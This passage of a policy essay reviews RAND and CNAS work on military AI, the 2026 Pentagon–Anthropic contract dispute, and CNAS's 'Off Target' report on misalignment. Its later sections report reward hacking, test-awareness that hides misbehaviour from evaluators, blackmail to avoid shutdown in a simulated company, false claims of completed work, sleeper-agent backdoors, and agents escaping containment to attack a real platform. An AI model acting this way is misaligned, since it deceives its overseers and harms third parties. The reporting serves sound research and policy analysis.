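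In the past, the side that relied on numbers had to spend more overall. AI could change this because a robotic aircraft needs no cockpit, life support or trained pilot, and can sit in storage for years like a missile. RAND researchers estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter would cost 4.7 times as much as an aircraft resembling the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. Three of the robotic aircraft would cost about 64 percent as much as one J-20. If both sides spent the same amount, each J-20 would have to be about 22 times as effective as each robotic aircraft to break even. These estimates cover only the aircraft, and cheap drones also need missiles, bases and enough range to reach the battle.

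The law also assumes that every aircraft can join the fight at once. If the 300 jets could catch the drones in two separate groups of 475, then by the same equations the jets would win both battles and finish with about 200 aircraft. MacKay's *Lanchester combat models* notes that Lanchester applied his model to Nelson's tactics at Trafalgar, where Nelson won by splitting the enemy's line.

Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, explains that missiles and drones arrive in salvos, and that the defender can shoot some of them down. This contradicts another assumption, that fire is continuous and damage builds up steadily. If a fleet can stop 30 missiles at a time, a salvo of 30 does no damage, but 20 missiles from a salvo of 50 get through. The naval researcher Wayne Hughes found that a weaker but well-dispersed force could destroy a stronger fleet of fewer ships by firing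 first. Davis concludes that troops should stay spread out until they have suppressed the enemy's drones, and then concentrate. His argument supports buying weapons in large numbers but not gathering them in one place.

The historical evidence for the square law is mixed. It explains 99 percent of the variation in the records of Iwo Jima, according to *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), but a linear version explains 90 percent, so Iwo Jima is not a demanding test. The basic laws did not fit the Battle of Kursk, where terrain and changing tactics seem to have changed the loss rates during the fighting.

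Even if the side with more drones does win future wars, that side may not be the United States. Ukraine, with only the world's 57th largest economy, can afford four million drones a year, and Davis asks what China could produce. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) think that masses of cheap unmanned systems could help the US military defeat an opponent with larger forces. That would be much harder if the opponent built them just as fast.

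### Deception, command and cyber defence

Scharre expects AI to make the battlefield more transparent, but Burdette and colleagues think the fog of war may thicken, because the side that is hiding can also use AI. Edward Geist, one of the seven, had already described "fog of war machines" with a co-author in RAND's *Military Deception* (2019). These are automated planners that would direct decoys, send false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. They might also reveal some real units to add confusion. Geist and his co-author argued in the original War on the Rocks article that software that detects fakes would probably help little, because an enemy could plant signs of fakery in its genuine signals.

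Part of the 2026 argument is that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. This is a fairly weak point, since a commander rarely needs a perfect answer and approximate methods often work well. A better argument is that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have. If 20 launchers and 180 decoys look identical to every available sensor, the best possible analyst can only give each object a one in ten chance of being real. A new sensor might tell them apart, so much depends on whether good decoys stay cheaper than good sensors. Davis also doubts that the battlefield will become fully transparent, but he expects sensors to keep getting cheaper and thinks it will be very hard to gather a large force unseen.

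Burdette and colleagues expect armies to keep mission command, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units choose how to achieve them, rather than adopt a single headquarters that plans everything or swarms that decide for themselves. They see information as the main constraint, even with AI, because a forward unit sees things that headquarters can't, while headquarters knows about the rest of the war. This argument is most convincing when jamming cuts communications. With reliable links, headquarters could see much of what the unit sees, and a commander would have more reason to centralise.

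In cyber conflict, the authors expect AI to help the defence in the long run. An attacker now needs only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while the defender must protect them all. If AI helps programmers remove flaws before release, attackers will have fewer to exploit. But the benefit will come slowly to armed forces that still run old software, and attackers can use AI to search that software for flaws in the meantime. The defender's own AI may also become a target, since an enemy who took over an AI security monitor could gain access to the entire network.

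The authors advise the US military to use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. They expect this to be as much an organisational problem as a technical one, a view close to Scharre's on institutions. The Pentagon would have to accept losing drones and resist loading each one with expensive features. Its January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) questions whether the US military can change that much soon.

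### The limits RAND's authors set

RAND's European branch had surveyed a wider set of dangers in *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a short initial study for the British defence and foreign ministries. Black and colleagues wrote it because most earlier research had looked at battlefield tactics or civilian AI. They were concerned with escalation, the stability of nuclear deterrence, terrorists or other groups acquiring biological weapons, and the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence. They stressed how uncertain all of this was and called their ranking of the risks provisional.

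The later American reports are more practical, as are most of the limits they propose. Warren and colleagues want a risk assessment for every AI tool an intelligence unit proposes, and Marcellino and colleagues want trained users and clear legal authority. These conditions would make adoption more careful, but policymakers would still have to decide whom the military may target with AI-written propaganda and which attacks a machine may begin without human approval.

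Any rule on approving attacks would also affect the case for cheap drones, because much of the saving comes from doing without pilots. A military that needed one operator for each of 950 drones would have to train and pay 950 people. If each operator supervised 50 drones, it would need only 19, but each would have far less time to check an attack before approving it.

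## CNAS on alignment and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic (2026)

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had a contract dispute over which attacks a machine may begin without human approval. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to expand the department's use of AI. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), drawing mostly on undisputed facts.

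In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, and the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company.

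Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the department makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, so a promise to act lawfully would leave gaps. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits on autonomous warfare or surveillance, and couldn't see how the department used the model. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier. In court, the company said the government was punishing it for public criticism.

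Officials replied that Anthropic should not add limits beyond those in the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, wrote that the company wanted a role in approving operations. By his account, its leaders said in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and he warned that the company could alter or disable the model during a war. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, objected to a supplier's "private veto over lawful operations".

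The evidence in Lin's court gave little support to the fear of sabotage. Anthropic can't reach, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it, and the government backed away from the claim that it could. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the formal designation, Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close". The department has a better argument about who sets the limits. "Any lawful use" would cover autonomous weapons, since Directive 3000.09 allows them after senior review. A military can reasonably object to asking a company's permission in the middle of an operation, but the department could have bought from another company without labeling Anthropic a danger.

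### Two courts and two laws

The courts have disagreed, partly because the department relied on two different laws. Lin ruled for Anthropic in March, and on 27 August she ruled for it again on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a chance to respond first and violated the procurement law the government had invoked.

Anthropic brought its challenge under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation, giving more weight to the dangers of judges managing military supply in wartime than to one company's financial losses (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found "ample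 support" for the view that Claude posed a national-security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit every frontier model, so replacing Claude with another company's model wouldn't remove the danger of unpredictability. Distrust of the supplier would be a better reason for excluding only Anthropic, and the two courts differ on whether the government had good grounds for that distrust.

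On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

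OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. By June the department had put language models on its classified and unclassified networks and was adding more. Three million military and civilian staff had access, and more than a million had used them.

### Scharre on speed and control

RAND does not appear to have published a study of the dispute, but Scharre responded within days. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), published on 4 March, he argues that the United States must adopt AI faster and keep it under human control. He admits that control becomes harder as adoption succeeds. Once machines analyse the intelligence and choose the targets, people can't check everything and will have to trust the system. Yet language models invent facts and tell users what they want to hear, and an enemy can poison their training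 data or leave false information for them to find. Scharre also warns of models that secretly pursue goals of their own, which he calls a new kind of insider threat.

In April his Foreign Policy article *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) discussed AI agents, which take actions rather than just answer questions. He expected armed forces to adopt them over the next few years for work ranging from maintenance to offensive hacking, and thought the dangers went beyond the autonomous weapons at issue in the Anthropic dispute. The article followed a war in which the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran and used AI to help rank targets and plan strikes.

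Scharre's June 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, *Losing the War of the Future*, describes commanders directing swarms of thousands of drones that coordinate among themselves. At that scale, human control in his sense can't require a person to approve every action. A commander sets the mission and its limits, and most of the control comes from testing the system beforehand. Scharre wants rules mainly because a military needs weapons that work as intended, and one bad failure can destroy confidence in them. He recalls that after the Patriot missile system shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the military effectively stopped using it for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

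Scharre calls it a fallacy that policies or worries about ethics hold back adoption. He blames slow purchasing, bureaucracy and military culture. His best examples involve drones. The Navy turned its planned carrier-based combat drone into a refuelling aircraft, which he attributes to a wish to protect pilots' jobs. The Replicator programme of 2023 aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but produced hundreds. He welcomes the January strategy's monthly "barrier removal board", which can waive the department's own rules, and the strategy's requirement that officials justify within seven days any refusal to share data.

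The drone cases don't settle the matter for language models. A million users by June suggests that the bureaucracy can move quickly when its leaders insist, but the department's plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil ran into an ethical restriction. That restriction came from Anthropic, not from the Pentagon's own rules, and Scharre has some evidence that the Pentagon's rules can help. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI after Google left Project Maven in 2018, and he credits them with easing researchers' concerns and improving the military's procedures. In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to keep refusing the department's demands, and more than 600 at Google asked the company to stay out of classified work. Scharre thinks defence leaders mismanaged the crisis.

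Elsewhere in the essay, he writes that he believes Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, partly because Chinese companies train theirs on the output of American models. As in *Four Battlegrounds*, he therefore stresses fast adoption and chip controls. He wants Washington to restore its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, since running AI widely takes computing power. The short lag also makes the loss of one supplier look less serious, because if a rival can nearly match the best American model within months, the Pentagon could manage with the second-best one. Losing the engineers' cooperation would do more harm, since they know how the models fail.

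### Why misalignment is different

Three weeks after Scharre's first article, Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu examined the insider threat in detail in CNAS's *Off Target* (2026). The paper is about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues an objective other than the one its developers or users intended. This can arise in ordinary training, without any adversary. The procurement law at issue in Lin's court defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, so it is a poor tool against misalignment.

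The paper starts from a difference between AI and older software, building on Josh Wallin's *Safe and Effective*, a March 2025 CNAS study of military testing. Engineers can check what a conventional program will do by tracing its rules. A neural network's behaviour comes from as many as trillions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can read those numbers to predict how it will act in every situation.

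An unreliable system usually gets safer as it becomes more capable, but a misaligned one may get more dangerous, because a targeting system that has learned to pursue the wrong targets will become better at finding them. A misaligned system's errors also tend to add up. An unreliable logistics program might waste fuel in some places and save it in others, whereas a misaligned one would keep erring in the same direction and might work against attempts to correct it.

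Withers and his co-authors describe two ways this can happen. In specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, a system exploits a flaw in how it is scored. The boat-racing program in Scharre's book did this when it scored points without finishing the course. So did a robotic arm trained to grasp objects by human evaluators who watched it through a camera. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp. In goal misgeneralisation, the scoring is right but the system learns a different goal that also earns points. One program learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a course. Tests with the coin in its usual place could not have revealed a fault, but when researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the right.

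### When the model recognises the test

Another difficulty is that frontier models can recognise when they are being tested. In some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with below 10 percent for its predecessor. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness.

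Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 5 percent of the situations it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 10 percent of its tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 4.5 percent of all tests. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 80 percent of its tests, they will see misbehaviour in 1 percent. The successor would look more than four times safer in testing but misbehave just as often in use.

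Withers and his co-authors trace part of the problem to developers' greater reliance since late 2024 on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training reinforces any undetected shortcut that earns the reward. Models that learn to cheat this way can also become more prone to sabotage and deception elsewhere. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes that reasoning reveals a plan to deceive. If the government rejected every model with such passages, it could make the problem worse, because developers might train models to hide the reasoning without changing the behaviour.

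The experimental evidence is less direct than the warnings. In the best-known test, from June 2025, Anthropic researchers placed models in a simulated company with access to emails about an executive's affair and plans to shut the models down. Leading models regularly chose blackmail. The CNAS paper acknowledges that critics reasonably called such scenarios unrealistic, but replies that a failure in a contrived setting still limits what a developer can promise about other settings. That reply is fair, although the test doesn't show how often a model would fail in a military headquarters. Better evidence comes from conversations representative of OpenAI's real traffic, in which GPT-5 sometimes invented facts or claimed to have done things it had not, while its own reasoning showed otherwise.

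*Off Target* also cites Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiment, in which models behaved normally until a trigger appeared, and safety training did not remove this hidden behaviour. It dates the paper to January 2025, but the paper came out in January 2024. The result shows that safety training may fail to remove a hidden fault. Because the researchers put the behaviour there deliberately, it does not show that such a fault will arise by accident.

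In March the authors wrote that misbehaviour had been more severe in experiments than in deployed systems. But that summer OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests, as Ben Hayum of CNAS notes in *Sovereign Agents*. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

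These agents were still being tested, so the incident doesn't show that deployed systems are as bad as experimental ones. But it makes the comparison less reassuring, because the victim was a real company outside the experiment. The agents' apparent motive was also close to reward hacking, which the CNAS authors had linked to current training methods.

### From capability to trust

Withers, Kim and Chiu suspect that misalignment is more likely in military use. War produces situations that training did not cover, and an enemy will deliberately create more of them. Stories about military AI turning on its operators are common in training data and may influence how models behave in military settings. Developers also train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while armed forces need secrecy, deception and force, but only when authorised. Teaching a model to deceive an enemy but never its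 own commander is harder than teaching it not to deceive at all. These are plausible reasons rather than findings, and they note that researchers have barely studied whether military settings change a model's behaviour.

Until recently, models' weak capabilities limited the damage they could do. Agencies kept them away from sensitive data, gave them no authority to carry out decisions and ran cyber tools in isolated environments. More capable models are more useful with wider access, so the pressure to lift these restrictions grows as models improve. The authors therefore expect trust to replace capability as the main limit on adoption. They worry most about models that could copy themselves to outside computers, where operators could no longer shut them down, and about models that help build their successors and could pass on their faults.

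In its January strategy, the Pentagon accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but it doesn't define alignment there. Its AI lexicon measures alignment by whether a model represents "human preferences or values", which is broader than CNAS's concern with whether a system pursues its assigned goal. Officials could tolerate an answer that offends someone's values far more easily than a planning system that pursues the wrong objective.

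Some of the paper's recommendations would help the government judge a model for itself. The paper recommends that agencies hire alignment specialists, build realistic test environments that resemble military networks, and check that their safeguards would work even if a model could not be trusted. It also recommends that federal research agencies fund work that competing companies neglect. It favours cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing trade secrets, although these methods need more development. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded the paper. It is a large funder of AI safety research, so the paper's call for more alignment research is in line with its interests.

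The paper's advice on suppliers is the most relevant to the dispute. It says agencies should consider buying from at least two independent developers for sensitive work, so that a fault in one model doesn't affect everything and one model can check another. Excluding Anthropic still leaves the Pentagon several companies, but removes one of the few at the frontier. Using two suppliers may also offer less protection than expected, because their models can share a fault and one might not detect it in the other. The paper reports pronounced reward hacking in both OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

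That is a good argument for their other proposal, to use a range of outside evaluators, because developers have a conflict of interest and one evaluator may catch what another misses. The Pentagon would still need its own staff to commission the evaluations and understand the results. Congress has ordered it to develop standard assessments of AI models, but the proposed cut to its operational testing office could make that harder.
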